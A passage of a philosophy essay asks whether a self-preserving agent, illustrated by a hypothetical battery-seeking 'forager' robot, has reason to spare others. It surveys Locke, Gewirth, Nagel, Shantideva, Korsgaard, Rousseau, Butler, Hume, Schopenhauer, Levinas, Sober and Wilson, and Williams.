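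The forager really is somebody's workmanship. Its builder presumably owns both machines, so if the forager drains the neighbour, it damages the builder's property. But that wrongs the builder, not the neighbour. Mack (2022), in *Natural Rights*, makes the same objection to Locke's argument about people. If Abe kills Bea for fun, the argument shows that Abe has violated God's right over Bea, but it gives Bea no right of her own, so she would have had no complaint if God had given Abe permission.

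Mack thinks Locke's sentence also makes sense without the theology. You have reason to seek your own preservation, and everyone else has a similar reason to seek theirs. Mack argues that this can't mean you should adopt everyone's ends as your own, because you would then exist almost entirely for other people's purposes. He concludes that you should leave others free to pursue their ends.

However, other people's reasons may affect what I should do only by helping me predict how they will behave. A general who sees that the enemy has excellent reasons to hold a bridge takes them into account by attacking at night. Mack could reply that Abe acts against reason if he uses Bea as material, since she doesn't exist for his purposes. But without a creator, stones don't exist for Abe's purposes either, and he may still use them. An egoist accepts that Bea, unlike a stone, has purposes of her own,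 but asks why Abe should give them any weight.

Locke also quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who argued that I can't expect others to satisfy my desire for good treatment unless I satisfy theirs, since we are equals with the same nature. Hooker adds that if I do harm, I must expect to suffer, because others have no reason to love me more than I love them. Hobbes could have agreed with that last claim, since it is a prediction of how equals respond to harm. It gives the forager no reason to spare a stranger that can't respond.

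Even if we accept the theology, Locke's duty applies only when the agent's own preservation "comes not in competition". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, some scholars conclude that Locke let the right to preserve ourselves trump any duty to others. More think he put duties first, and most find in his work a general duty to help preserve mankind, including charity towards people who have no other way to live. If the first group is right, a person in the forager's position would have to spare the stranger when their own charge was at 85 per cent, but could drain it when they were down to 2 per cent.

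### The consistent egoist

Without the theological premise, Locke's inference runs into a difficulty about how to generalise a reason. Suppose I decide against an act because it will destroy me. Consistency requires me to treat like cases alike, so I can't say that this is a reason for me but that nobody else could have a similar one. But I can generalise my reason in two ways:

- *Each for itself*: for every agent *x*, *x* has a reason to prevent the destruction of *x*.
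- *Each for all*: for every agent *x* and every agent *y*, *x* has a reason to prevent the destruction of *y*.

Both principles apply to everyone, and neither names a particular agent. "This will destroy me" seems to support only the principle that each agent should preserve itself, which makes the reason agent-relative. An agent that follows this principle can drain the stranger without contradicting itself, as long as it accepts that the stranger would have been just as reasonable in draining it.

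The charge that egoism is arbitrary is harder to answer. If someone cared only about the destruction of agents built on a Tuesday, we could ask why Tuesdays mattered. Egoism is less strange, because it favours each agent once, from that agent's own point of view. But we can still ask why being *me* should matter so much more than being built on a Tuesday.

Sidgwick thought the distinction between individuals was fundamental, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he explained how an egoist could avoid being argued out of his position. If the egoist says only that he ought to aim at his own happiness, Sidgwick saw no way to prove to him that he should aim at everybody's. But if the egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he must accept that an equal amount of anyone else's happiness is just as important from that point of view. Sidgwick found both prudence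 and universal benevolence reasonable, but never managed to reconcile them when they conflict.

This shows only that egoism is consistent, and false views can be consistent too. An egoist still needs a positive reason to think that an agent's only reasons are to benefit itself. Moran (2025) argues in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* that egoism about motives often seems obvious because people confuse the subject of a desire with its object. Any desire I act on is mine, but it needn't be about me. I might want a tree to grow or a tyrant to fall. The same goes for reasons. The forager's reasons, if it has any, all belong to the forager, but it doesn't follow that they all concern its own battery.

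Sidgwick's egoist avoids inconsistency as long as he is careful about what he claims. So his opponents can argue either that he must claim more than he wants to or that it doesn't matter which person is him.

### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth took the former approach in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He thought that anyone who acts makes claims they can't consistently reserve for themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his argument from the agent's point of view, roughly as follows.

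1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, in the sense of worth achieving by my own standards.
2. I can't generally achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people therefore ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, which means that I have a right to them.
4. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
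5. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth defines freedom as control over one's behaviour through one's own informed and unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, food and shelter, and the conditions for keeping and extending one's abilities. The purpose in line 1 can be wicked. A burglar thinks stealing the jewellery is worthwhile, so the argument applies to him too.

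Gewirth's argument doesn't rely on a drive to survive. A novelist with no fear of death still has to be alive to finish her book, so by line 2 she must regard her life as something she needs. Gewirth claims that every agent has to accept the conclusion from its own standpoint or contradict itself. He doesn't try to derive rights directly from facts about what agents need.

Beyleveld, who has defended the argument at book length, acknowledges in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011) that it has met with "widespread scepticism". Most of the problems arise at line 3, where the agent moves from needing something to having a right to it.

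In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends this step by supposing that I deny having the right. I would then have to deny that others ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. So I would have to accept that they may take these things from me, and therefore that it is permissible for me not to have them. This is supposed to contradict what I have already accepted, that I must have them.

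Whether there is a contradiction depends on what "must" means. A burglar might whisper to his partner that the householder must not wake up, and still believe, without contradicting himself, that she is entitled to wake up. By "must" he means that his plan requires her to stay asleep, not that it would be wrong for her to wake up.

The philosopher Martin Golding raised a similar objection. Gewirth replied that the "must" and the "may" in his argument both express practical requirements based on the agent's own needs. This restores the contradiction, but it seems to weaken the right in line 3, which now means only that my needs require others to leave me alone. The burglar would have a right in that sense too, because he needs the householder to stay asleep.

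Gewirth could reply that the burglar needs her to sleep only for this one job, whereas he needs life and freedom for everything he will ever do. That makes them much more important to him. But my need for your cooperation, however great, doesn't by itself mean that you owe it to me.

Golding also suggested that someone who cares nothing for morality could avoid the argument by neither claiming rights nor denying that he has them. Gewirth says that he had already considered this objection, and that it would succeed if such a person could do without every concept of this kind, but he thinks nobody can. He argues that if only one act will save the amoralist's life, the amoralist must accept that he ought to do it, then that he ought to be free to do it, and so that other people ought not to stop him. But this repeats the disputed step from what one person has reason to do to what others ought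 to do. A condemned prisoner may have every reason to climb the wall, but it doesn't follow that the guard ought to let him.

### From my right to everyone's

Suppose we grant the agent a right based on its own needs, which Gewirth calls a prudential right. He thinks it becomes a moral right in line 5, when the agent extends it to every other agent. Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, reviews several critics who think that generalising a prudential claim can produce only more prudential claims. In effect, they accept that each agent must claim the right for itself, but deny that this commits it to claiming the right for all agents.

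R. M. Hare, for example, argued that what other people ought prudentially to do depends on what is good for them, so I can't use a prudential "ought" to tell them to serve my interests. Gewirth replied that Hare had put "prudentially" in the wrong place. The agent is saying, for prudential reasons of its own, that others ought to leave it alone, not that doing so would be prudent for them. This is a fair correction, but Christopher McMahon asks why anybody else should have a reason to comply. Being cold may give me a good reason to demand your coat without giving you a reason to hand it over.

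Bauhn argues that a prudent agent has to think of herself as an agent in general. She doesn't know what she will want in ten years, so she values whatever any agent would need for any purpose. Once she sees herself this way, he thinks, she must accept that all other agents have the same rights. But a traveller who doesn't know where she is going will also pack what any traveller would need, such as water and matches, and she packs only for herself. Uncertainty about her future purposes gives the agent a reason to protect her own freedom in general, but it isn't clear how it gives her a reason to protect anyone else's.

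If Gewirth could establish line 3, he would have a good answer to another objection, that the strong might claim rights because they are strong. He points out that an agent who based its right on its strength would have to accept that it would have no right if it were weak. But by line 3, every agent must hold that it has the right, whatever else is true of it. So it can base the right only on having purposes. This would protect weak agents whom the arguments of Hobbes and Gauthier do not cover.

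*Safety without alignment* (2023) reports that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have checked a version of Gewirth's argument by computer. Gewirth thought the step from "I" to all agents was purely logical, and *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes how to express such steps in a formal language. This is useful because critics can no longer simply dismiss the argument as muddled. But a proof checker can show only that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that needing something gives anyone a right to it.

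### My future self and other people

Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*, argues that concern for others is a requirement of reason, not a matter of sympathy. He compares it with prudence: if I will need to speak Italian next month, I have a reason to start learning now, even if I have no desire to do so today. If I agreed that I would have a reason to speak it next month but denied that this gave me any reason to act now, I would be treating the present as the only real time, when it is just one time among many.

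Nagel thinks I make a similar mistake when I accept that other people have reasons but deny that these give me any reason to act. I am just one person among many equally real people. When someone asks, "How would you like it if somebody did that to you?", Nagel takes the point to be that I would resent it as well as dislike it. My resentment suggests that I would think the other person had a reason to stop.

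Nagel's main argument is that I can think of myself from the outside, as a particular person whose hand is caught in a door, and should be able to make the same judgements about that person as I make about myself. When I judge that I have a reason to free my hand, I accept a justification for freeing it, and this moves me to act. But if my reason is only that the hand is mine, the impersonal judgement doesn't move me to act, and I can't fully think of myself as one person among others. Nagel calls this failure practical solipsism. He concluded that any genuine reason to promote an end must be a reason for anyone to promote it.

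An egoist can reply that he accepts the impersonal judgement that the person with the trapped hand has a reason to free it, whoever that person is, but isn't moved to act until he learns that he is that person. Nagel needs to show that a judgement about someone's reasons must come with some motivation for whoever makes it, and this is very close to what he is trying to prove. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* also questions Nagel's claim that only impersonal judgements about objective reasons can motivate.

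Helping my future self also differs from helping another person. If I spend this evening learning Italian, I will benefit next month, but if I spend it helping you, you benefit and I may get nothing. To someone who thinks it matters who benefits, this looks like an excellent reason to be prudent without being altruistic.

Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons are reasons for everyone. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he accepted that some are agent-relative. If I badly want to climb Kilimanjaro, I have a reason to climb it, but you don't have much reason to help me. He still thought everyone has a reason to relieve severe pain, whoever is suffering it, because pain seems just as awful when we stop thinking about whose it is. This position is more modest and more plausible, but it makes the argument depend on what pain is like, and a drive to stay in existence needn't involve any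 pain.

### Suffering without an owner

Shantideva, an Indian Buddhist monk of about the eighth century, compared future selves with other people long before Nagel. In verses 90 to 103 of the eighth chapter of his *Bodhicaryavatara*, he argues that we should protect others as we protect ourselves. He reasons that other people dislike fear and suffering just as he does, and asks what makes him so special that he protects himself and not them.

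He then considers the objection that others' suffering doesn't hurt me. He answers that my future suffering doesn't hurt me now either, yet I still guard against it. Another objection is that each sufferer should deal with their own pain. He replies that the foot's pain isn't the hand's, yet the hand still pulls the thorn from the foot.

A natural objection is that the hand and the foot belong to one person, who will also be there to suffer tomorrow. Shantideva denies that such a person exists, at least in the sense the objection needs. He compares a series of mental states to a queue, and a collection of body parts to an army. We have a single word for a queue, but a queue is nothing more than the people standing in it. If no suffering has an owner, it can't matter that some of it is mine. So if we should prevent any suffering, we should prevent all of it.

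This is a stronger attack on egoism than Nagel's, because it removes the fact that "each for itself" relies on. Sidgwick anticipated something like it when he asked why, if Hume was right that the permanent self is a fiction, one part of a series of feelings should care about another part of the same series any more than about a different series.

However, one could accept everything Shantideva says about selves and stop caring about anyone's future suffering, including one's own. He recognises that if suffering doesn't need preventing, this applies to his own as well as everyone else's. He replies that nobody denies that suffering should be prevented. He is probably right about that, but it is a separate premise, which we accept because we know what suffering is like. Consistency only requires us to treat everyone's suffering alike, which we could do by being indifferent to all of it.

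Paul Williams, in *Altruism and Reality* (1998), argues that Shantideva's denial of the self is either too weak or too strong. If Shantideva denies only a permanent soul and accepts that ordinary people exist, an egoist can still favor the ordinary person he is. If Shantideva denies ordinary people too, it is hard to see how pains can exist, since a pain seems to need someone to feel it. Defenders can reply that pains occur without owners, as rain occurs without a rainer, though many people find this hard to imagine.

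Shantideva's argument raises a further problem for anyone who wants to begin from self-preservation, because it works, if it works at all, by discrediting the agent's attachment to its own survival. If there is no lasting self, the drive to preserve one aims at something that doesn't exist. I might still have reason to prevent the pain of being destroyed, but I couldn't have a reason to save myself that I could extend to you.

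### Korsgaard on shared reasons

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Immanuel Kant, argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that the "each for itself" view rests on a mistaken picture of reasons. The egoist thinks reasons are private, so that each person needs some further reason to take any notice of another's. Korsgaard thinks reasons are public by nature, as meanings are, and she compares her argument with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language only one person could understand.

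One of Korsgaard's examples is a student and a teacher trying to arrange a meeting. The teacher has a letter to finish today, and the student has a dentist's appointment tomorrow. They treat the letter and the appointment as considerations for both of them and look for a time that fits, rather than each calculating privately whether the other's needs serve their own ends. She also points out how hard it is to hear someone's words as mere noise. If you call my name and I don't stop, I am ignoring you, which is different from not hearing you.

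Korsgaard is right that people often reason together, and an egoist who claims that nobody ever does is wrong. But the teacher and student in her example already want to meet. A general who attacks a bridge at night understands the enemy's reasons well and uses that understanding against them. He can admit that their reasons are public in the sense that others can understand them. Korsgaard needs more than her comparison with language to show that all reasons are public in the stronger sense that they must count with everyone who understands them.

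### Korsgaard on our good and the good of animals

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard gives a different argument, which covers animals that can't talk or reason with us. It depends on a distinction between functional and final goods. Regular oiling is a functional good for a car because it helps the car do what people use it for. Food is a functional good for a dog because it keeps the dog functioning. But the dog is also aware of its own condition through hunger, pain and pleasure, which lead it to pursue what is good for it. Korsgaard thinks this gives the dog a final good, which means that its life can go well or badly for the dog itself.

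Her argument from our own good to the good of other animals can be put like this.

1. When I choose to pursue my own good, I treat it as worth pursuing, and as something that others have reason to respect.
2. Much of what I pursue in this way, such as food, safety and relief from pain, is good for me because I am a creature with a final good, not because I am rational.
3. So I treat the good of a creature as important simply because it is a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
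4. Other animals are creatures of this kind.
5. So I am committed to treating their good as important too.

Line 2 is the most original part. Kant thought we owe duties only to rational beings, and someone might accept that their own good matters but say it matters because they are rational. Korsgaard replies that I want a toothache to stop because it hurts, not for the sake of my rationality, and a dog's toothache hurts too. This is a very good answer to anyone who already accepts line 1.

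Sidgwick's careful egoist wouldn't accept that consistency requires him to value other lives. He goes to the dentist because the toothache is bad for *him*, and he doesn't say that anyone else has reason to care. Korsgaard thinks a rational agent can't stop there, because it has to ask whether its desires justify its actions, and a justification should be one that others could accept. But the egoist believes he has a justification, which is that each person has reason to pursue their own good. He can offer it to everyone, and everyone could act on it, though they would often get in each other's way.

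Most people aren't careful egoists. Someone with a broken leg who shouts for help generally thinks passers-by have a reason to stop, and would be angry if they stepped over her. If she thinks her pain alone gives strangers this reason, she can't easily deny that other people's pain, or a dog's, gives her a reason to help. So Korsgaard's argument, like Nagel's, is hard for people to reject if they already make claims on others.

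### How much special concern for oneself supports

Egoists may hope to answer the charge of arbitrariness by showing that it is reasonable to care about oneself in a special way. *Self Matters* (Guillot and O'Brien 2023) describes a drug trial in which you are one of ten participants. One of the ten received the active drug, which turns out to carry a high risk of paralysis. You feel sorry for whoever it was, but when you learn that it was you, your reaction is of a completely different kind.

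Kieran Setiya has argued that you have reason to care about yourself because you are human, which is the same reason you have to care about anyone. He thinks the mere fact that someone is you doesn't give you a further reason. On his view, it is reasonable to love yourself more than strangers, but only in the way that it is reasonable to love a friend more. If he is right, your reason to care about yourself is also a reason to care about other people, and the egoist's distinction between himself and others begins to look arbitrary.

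Guillot and O'Brien disagree with him. They argue that you set your ends and decide what is useful for achieving them, so you can't value anything without also valuing yourself as the one doing the valuing. On their view, you don't relate to yourself in this way as a means to an end, and you can't relate to anyone else in this way. They take this to be a reason to care about yourself that holds only because that person is you.

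But they deny that it is a reason to put yourself first. They think that what happens to you matters to you in a different way, but not necessarily more. They borrow a comparison with fire insurance from Richard Wollheim. If I insure my own house and not yours, this doesn't show that I would rather your house burned down than mine. They also think that anyone who understands their own self-concern will understand that others have it too. So even if they have found the special reason that Setiya couldn't find, it doesn't make other people's destruction count for nothing.

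In *The Ethics of Self-Concern*, Cottingham (1991) defends putting yourself first to some extent, though he later had reservations about parts of the paper. He quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price, who thought it "right and fit" to prefer yourself to another when all else is equal. For example, if spending my free afternoon on you or on myself would do equal good, I may spend it on myself just because it is mine. Cottingham thinks that anyone who rejected this would have to give up careers, friendships and most of what people ordinarily do.

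He adds that if my neighbour's house is on fire, my afternoon off should come second. So a preference for oneself can decide between equal stakes, and perhaps between somewhat unequal ones, but it has limits. If two agents have as much to lose as each other and a single battery charge could save only one, the agent that holds the charge may keep it. This doesn't justify an agent with 85 per cent charge killing another to top itself up.

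### Whether the forager meets the conditions

These arguments are about what an agent must accept if it already judges something to be good, claims something from others, or thinks of itself as one individual among many. The forager, which looks for current when its charge is low, does none of these things.

Gewirth defines an agent as someone who can control their behaviour by unforced choice, knowing the relevant circumstances, in pursuit of purposes they regard as good. The forager with the map might meet part of this definition, since it chooses between routes. But it doesn't regard a full battery as good, any more than Quinn's radio man sees anything good in a radio being on. *Safety without alignment* holds that if Gewirth's argument works, its conclusion binds any human and any artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). That could be true of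 a machine that acted for purposes and reasoned about them. It would be bound because it could reason about its purposes, whether or not it also had a drive to stay running.

Locke says that the law of nature teaches everyone "who will but consult it", but the forager can consult only its gauge and its map. If its builder improved the map to show both machines as identical dots, the forager could locate itself among others, but it still wouldn't be thinking of itself as just one of them in Nagel's sense. It makes no judgements about its own reasons, so it has none to apply to the other machine.

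Korsgaard's argument about animals requires that the agent treat its own good as worth pursuing and that the victim have a final good. A dog qualifies as a victim but probably not as an agent, so we would owe it decent treatment, but it would owe nothing to a cat. The forager seems to qualify as neither. Charge is good for it only in the way that oil is good for a car, because the forager isn't aware of its own state the way a hungry dog is.

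Shantideva's argument requires the least of the agent. If suffering is bad no matter whose it is, a hedgehog's suffering is bad whether or not the forager that runs over it can make judgements. The forager therefore arguably has a reason to avoid the hedgehog, although it could never recognise that reason. It would have the same reason even if it had no drive to preserve itself.

An engineer could give the forager a loudspeaker that announced "I have a right to my charge" whenever another machine's plug came near. If the forager then drained its neighbour, its behaviour would conflict with the sentence as we understand it, but it would be odd to accuse the forager of inconsistency. Similarly, a car alarm goes off when someone interferes with the car, but we wouldn't say the car had contradicted itself if it later rolled into the one behind.

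## Does concern for others need a source of its own?

Threats, a wider self and consistency are all ways of extending an agent's concern for itself to others. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that people need no such extension, because nature gave them two separate concerns. In his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), he names two principles "prior to reason". One is a passionate interest in our own well-being and preservation. The other, which he calls pity, is a natural reluctance to see any sentient being suffer or die, especially one like ourselves.

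Rousseau thinks pity restrains people from harming others. He says that someone who doesn't resist pity will never harm another person, or any other sentient being, except when his own preservation is at stake and he has to put himself first. For example, a strong man living before there were societies won't rob a weak child or a sick old man of food if he hopes to find his own elsewhere. Neither Hobbes nor Gauthier could give the strong man a reason to spare the child, who can't fight back and has nothing to trade. If the forager had pity, and took the stranger in the ditch for a sentient being, it would leave the stranger alone when its own charge was at 85 per cent, though it might still drain the stranger when its own charge was at 2 per cent.

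Rousseau complains that Hobbes overlooked pity and included in the drive for self-preservation many passions that only society produces. Without those passions, he argues, people who merely wanted to stay alive would seldom have bloody quarrels. The forager is a counterexample to that last claim. It has no pride or sense of property, but a shortage of working posts still gives it a reason to attack.

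Rousseau's evidence for pity is mostly anecdotal. He says that horses dislike stepping on a living body. He also borrows an example from Bernard Mandeville, a writer with a low opinion of human motives, in which a prisoner watches through a window as a wild beast tears a child apart. The prisoner is in no danger, but the sight torments him. Rousseau admits that his account of early humans is conjecture and that pity often fails. The Greek tyrant Alexander of Pherae avoided tragedies in case people saw him weep, yet he listened unmoved to the cries of citizens he had condemned. Rousseau says that a philosopher who hears a murder under his window can put his hands over his ears and argue with himself until he no longer identifies with the victim.

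If pity were only a dislike of seeing and hearing pain, the philosopher's trick would satisfy him completely. Rousseau thinks pity is more than that, since he equates wanting someone not to suffer with wanting them to be happy. But he doesn't show that distress at the sight of suffering comes with such a desire.

### Butler on self-love

Some people suspect that no one can desire another person's good for its own sake, because anyone who acts on pity does what they want and gets some satisfaction from it. Joseph Butler argues in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) that self-love could never be our only motive.

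1. Self-love is a general desire for one's own happiness.
2. Happiness consists in getting the particular things that our appetites and affections are directed at, such as food or honour.
3. Getting these things pleases us only because we already have an appetite for them. Otherwise we would enjoy eating food no more than swallowing a stone.
4. So a person who had self-love and no other desires could never be happy.

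Line 3 is doubtful because the smell of lilac can please someone who didn't want to smell anything. Elliott Sober has also pointed out that the desire for food might come from a desire for pleasure and a belief that eating is pleasant. In that case people would want food only as a means to pleasure, as the hedonist says.

Butler has a better argument about words, which anticipates Moran's point that a desire of mine needn't be about me. If we called all my desires self-love because satisfying them pleases me, we would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his own advantage from one who ruins himself to save a friend or destroy an enemy. Butler thinks benevolence, ambition and revenge are equally disinterested, because each aims at something other than the agent's own happiness. His argument allows that people could be benevolent, but it doesn't show that anyone is.

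The forager doesn't have self-love in Butler's sense, since it never reflects on its own happiness. Its drive for charge is more like hunger. If a builder added a desire for the neighbour to have charge, the forager would have two appetites instead of one. Butler says that self-love excludes goodwill to others only "by not including it". In the same way, the forager's drive doesn't include concern for the neighbour, but doesn't rule it out either.

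Butler also compares benevolence to daylight, which a person enjoys no less when others enjoy it too. The comparison is too optimistic for a territory with only one working post, but any two appetites can compete. A person who loves both wine and books, for example, may have to choose between them.

### Sympathy and compassion

Hume tried to explain how we come to share other people's feelings. According to *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), we first form an idea of someone's feeling from signs in their face or voice. Our awareness of ourselves is always vivid, and some of that vividness passes to our ideas of people who resemble us or are close to us. The idea may become so vivid that it turns into the feeling itself. Hume says that seeing a surgeon's instruments laid out would distress him before the operation began.

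In Hume's account of sympathy, the self makes the idea of another's pain vivid, but it isn't the intended beneficiary, and the vividness doesn't settle what I then want. Hume thinks faint sympathy with someone's misery may only make us compare their condition with ours and despise them, while strong sympathy makes us care how their life goes. He also regards the link between loving someone and wanting them to be happy as a brute fact about our nature, and he sees no contradiction in creatures whose love came with a desire to make the loved person miserable. So on his account benevolence does need a source of its own, and even sympathy wouldn't produce it in a creature with a different nature.

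In his later *Enquiry*, Hume asks whether anyone out for a walk would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. Hardly anyone would, and it takes very little concern for the stranger to step aside when doing so is no trouble. The forager, as built, would tread on the toes if they were on the shortest route to a post.

Arthur Schopenhauer gave compassion a much larger role in an essay of 1840, which Project Gutenberg publishes in English as *The Basis of Morality*. He reasons that every act ultimately aims at making things better or worse for somebody, either the agent or someone else. An act aimed at the agent's own good is egoistic and has no moral worth. An act therefore has moral worth only when another's good moves the agent directly, and Schopenhauer thinks this happens only through compassion. His test excludes kindness meant to win respect, please God or perfect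 one's own character. It would also exclude the restraint of a forager that kept the peace because it expected to meet its neighbour again.

Schopenhauer recognises two degrees of compassion, a lower one that stops me from causing pain and a higher one that moves me to help. He derives the rule "Do harm to no one" from the lower degree. A person can adopt this rule in advance, which is useful because a surge of feeling would often come too late. He measures injustice as the harm done to the victim divided by the advantage to the wrongdoer. Suppose draining the neighbour shortens its life by 100 days. If the forager gains 2 days, the injustice is 100/2 = 50, but if the forager was about to die and gains 100 days, the injustice is 100/100 = 1. Schopenhauer says a starving man who steals a loaf commits a small wrong, whereas Rousseau would say the man may legitimately put himself first.

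Schopenhauer also sees why compassion must be more than a private discomfort. In his view, we never stop knowing that the other person is the one in pain, and we feel the distress as theirs. He was replying to the Italian writer Cassina, who had claimed that we pity people by briefly imagining that their pain is ours. If Schopenhauer is right, covering my ears doesn't give me what I want, because I want the other person to stop suffering.

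But Schopenhauer calls this process the great mystery of ethics, and he explains it by claiming that separate beings are fundamentally one. In *Schopenhauer on the Content of Compassion*, Marshall defends the traditional reading, on which compassion is the recognition of this unity. He is answering Sandra Shapshay, who objects, among other things, that compassion requires some distinction between the two people to remain. The objection matters because if I help you because you are really me, I seem to be serving my own good, in which case my act has no moral worth by Schopenhauer's own test. It is safer to accept his description of compassion without the metaphysics.

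Schopenhauer also has little to offer a sceptic. Cartwright explains that Schopenhauer took the moral sceptic to be a psychological egoist, who thinks people do apparently selfless things for their own well-being. Schopenhauer answers that some acts are obviously selfless, and he declines to argue with anyone who denies it.

### Levinas on the right to survive

Rousseau and Butler thought that concern for others exists alongside the drive to survive. The twentieth-century French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas thought that ethics begins when something interrupts that drive. *Responsibility in the Face of the Other* presents his view that when I meet another person face to face, I meet someone who can die and who asks me not to let him die alone. Meeting him makes me see that I may be taking up a place he needs. My duty to respond to him "suspends my natural right to self-survival", a right that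 Levinas identifies with Spinoza's conatus. He calls ethics "against nature" because it forbids me to put my own existence first.

If a person were in the forager's position with 2 per cent charge left, Rousseau would allow them to drain a human stranger and Levinas wouldn't.

Adams (2018) argues in *The Self and the Other in Levinas and Spinoza* that Levinas misreads Spinoza. Levinas treats the conatus, our striving to persist, as a selfish choice, but Spinoza thinks we have no choice about it. We can only strive well or badly, and someone who does it well will try to teach others to live by reason. Adams seems right about Spinoza, but Levinas's claim doesn't depend on getting Spinoza right. It also applies to Hobbes, who did give people in a state of war a right to one another's bodies.

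It is harder to say why we should believe Levinas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* explains that he describes and interprets the encounter with another person, which he thinks affects us before we have any thoughts about it, rather than setting out an ethical theory. Many people would recognise what he describes, because it is difficult to go on hurting someone who is looking at you in terror. But Alexander of Pherae presumably saw his victims' terror and hurt them anyway, and if someone feels nothing, a description of what others feel gives them no reason to stop. Levinas also accepts that the duty runs one way, from me to you, so if two people need the last place in a lifeboat, each owes it to the other, and his account doesn't tell us who should take it.

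Levinas regards the existence of animals as "a struggle for life without ethics", so he would presumably say the same of the forager. A builder could make the forager stop whenever its camera detected another machine's low-battery light, but this would interrupt its drive only mechanically, as a hand in the doorway interrupts a closing lift door.

### Is a direct motive more reliable?

Butler and Hume made psychological egoism look unnecessary but did not prove it false. In *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, Brunero (2002) reports that Sober and David Sloan Wilson doubted that experiments on helping, such as those of the psychologist Daniel Batson, could settle the matter, because an egoist can always suggest that the helper wanted an internal reward, such as a pleasant feeling. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson turned to natural selection instead.

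They treat parental care as a design problem. In animals whose young need care, selection favours parents who provide it. The parents could have a direct motive, an ultimate desire for the child to be well. With an indirect motive, a parent would ultimately desire only its own pleasure and freedom from pain. The child's distress would cause the parent pain, and it would help the child in order to end its own pain.

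Notes on Sober's argument at adambrown.info use the example of fruit flies, which need to live in humid places. A fly could find such places directly, by sensing humidity, or indirectly, by avoiding light, if dark places are usually humid. The indirect method fails in places that are dark but dry. Which method evolves depends on whether each was available to selection, how reliably each works and how much energy it uses. Sober and Wilson think the direct motive for helping others was as available as the indirect one and used no more energy, so reliability determines which evolved.

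To see why, suppose that a parent has noticed its child is in danger, and that each further step towards helping works 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure). A direct motive needs only one step, in which wanting the child to be safe leads the parent to act. An indirect motive needs three, because the danger must distress the parent, the parent must believe that helping is the best way to end the distress, and it must then act. The chance of helping is therefore 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A parent with both motives fails to help only when both motives fail. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.14, or less than 1 per cent.

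| Parent's motive | Helps in one emergency | Helps in five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect only | 86% | 46% |
| Direct only | 95% | 77% |
| Both | 99% | 96% |

Sober and Wilson conclude that selection probably gave parents a direct motive, perhaps with the indirect one as a backup. A parent with only the indirect motive might end its own distress without helping its child, like the forager that could restore its gauge by turning its camera away.

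The argument assumes that the extra links are liable to break, and in particular that the parent's belief about how to end its distress is an ordinary belief, which experience could change. A parent might discover that wine or a long walk works faster than comforting the baby. Stich questions this assumption in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, because minds also contain states that function partly like beliefs but are largely unaffected by other evidence. If selection had built the link between helping and relief into such a state, that link might almost never break. If each of the two extra links worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the indirect parent would help in 94.8 per cent of emergencies, almost as often as the direct one.

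Armin Schulz reassesses the dispute in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*. He reports that Stich finds three of Sober and Wilson's four evolutionary arguments unconvincing in themselves, and thinks the fourth, though plausible at first, leaves egoists several replies. Stich's objection shows that reliability alone can't settle what parents ultimately desire. But it relies on an egoistic parent who behaves almost exactly like an altruistic one. A mother who could never be persuaded that a sedative would serve her purpose as well as rescuing her child is an egoist only in how her motives are structured. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich later argued that even if people have altruistic motives, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation of them.

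Piccinini and Schulz, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classify desires by what is desired and how the desire arose. They call a desire for another's welfare "non-classical" altruism if it came from a mechanism that evolved only to increase its owner's fitness, or from being rewarded for having such desires. They still count it as altruism because it is a desire for the other's welfare. On this view, parental love isn't selfish merely because it helps to spread the parent's genes. This classification is sensible, and it fits Steinberg's point that a desire's origin doesn't determine its object.

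Self-preservation was probably never an animal's only drive. Selection favours leaving descendants, and a parent that always saved itself first would often leave fewer, so selection can explain a second drive that sometimes works against the first. Selection for parental care explains concern for strangers less well, though a tendency to respond to a baby's cry might easily extend to somebody else's baby. The forager has no young, so nothing in its history would have given it even this limited concern for others.

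### What an agent can have reason to do

A second drive, such as compassion, explains why someone spares others, but it doesn't necessarily give them a reason to. Schopenhauer rejected moral commands, and Hassan reads him as a kind of virtue ethicist who admires compassionate dispositions. On such a view, we can think poorly of someone who lacks compassion, but it doesn't follow that they are ignoring a reason. Hume says more bluntly that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

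The best-known modern form of this thought is Williams's condition that a person has reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motivations. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he calls these motivations the person's motivational set, and includes loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as well as desires. Deliberation can correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic, and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin, has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Deliberation can also involve imagination, as when someone vividly pictures what a plan would be like and stops wanting it.

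The case for this condition runs as follows.

1. If something is a reason for a person, they must be able to act for that reason.
2. Nobody acts without some motivation.
3. So if a person has a reason, there must be a way for them to come to be motivated by it.
4. If they could get there by deliberating from motivations they already have, the reason depends on those motivations.
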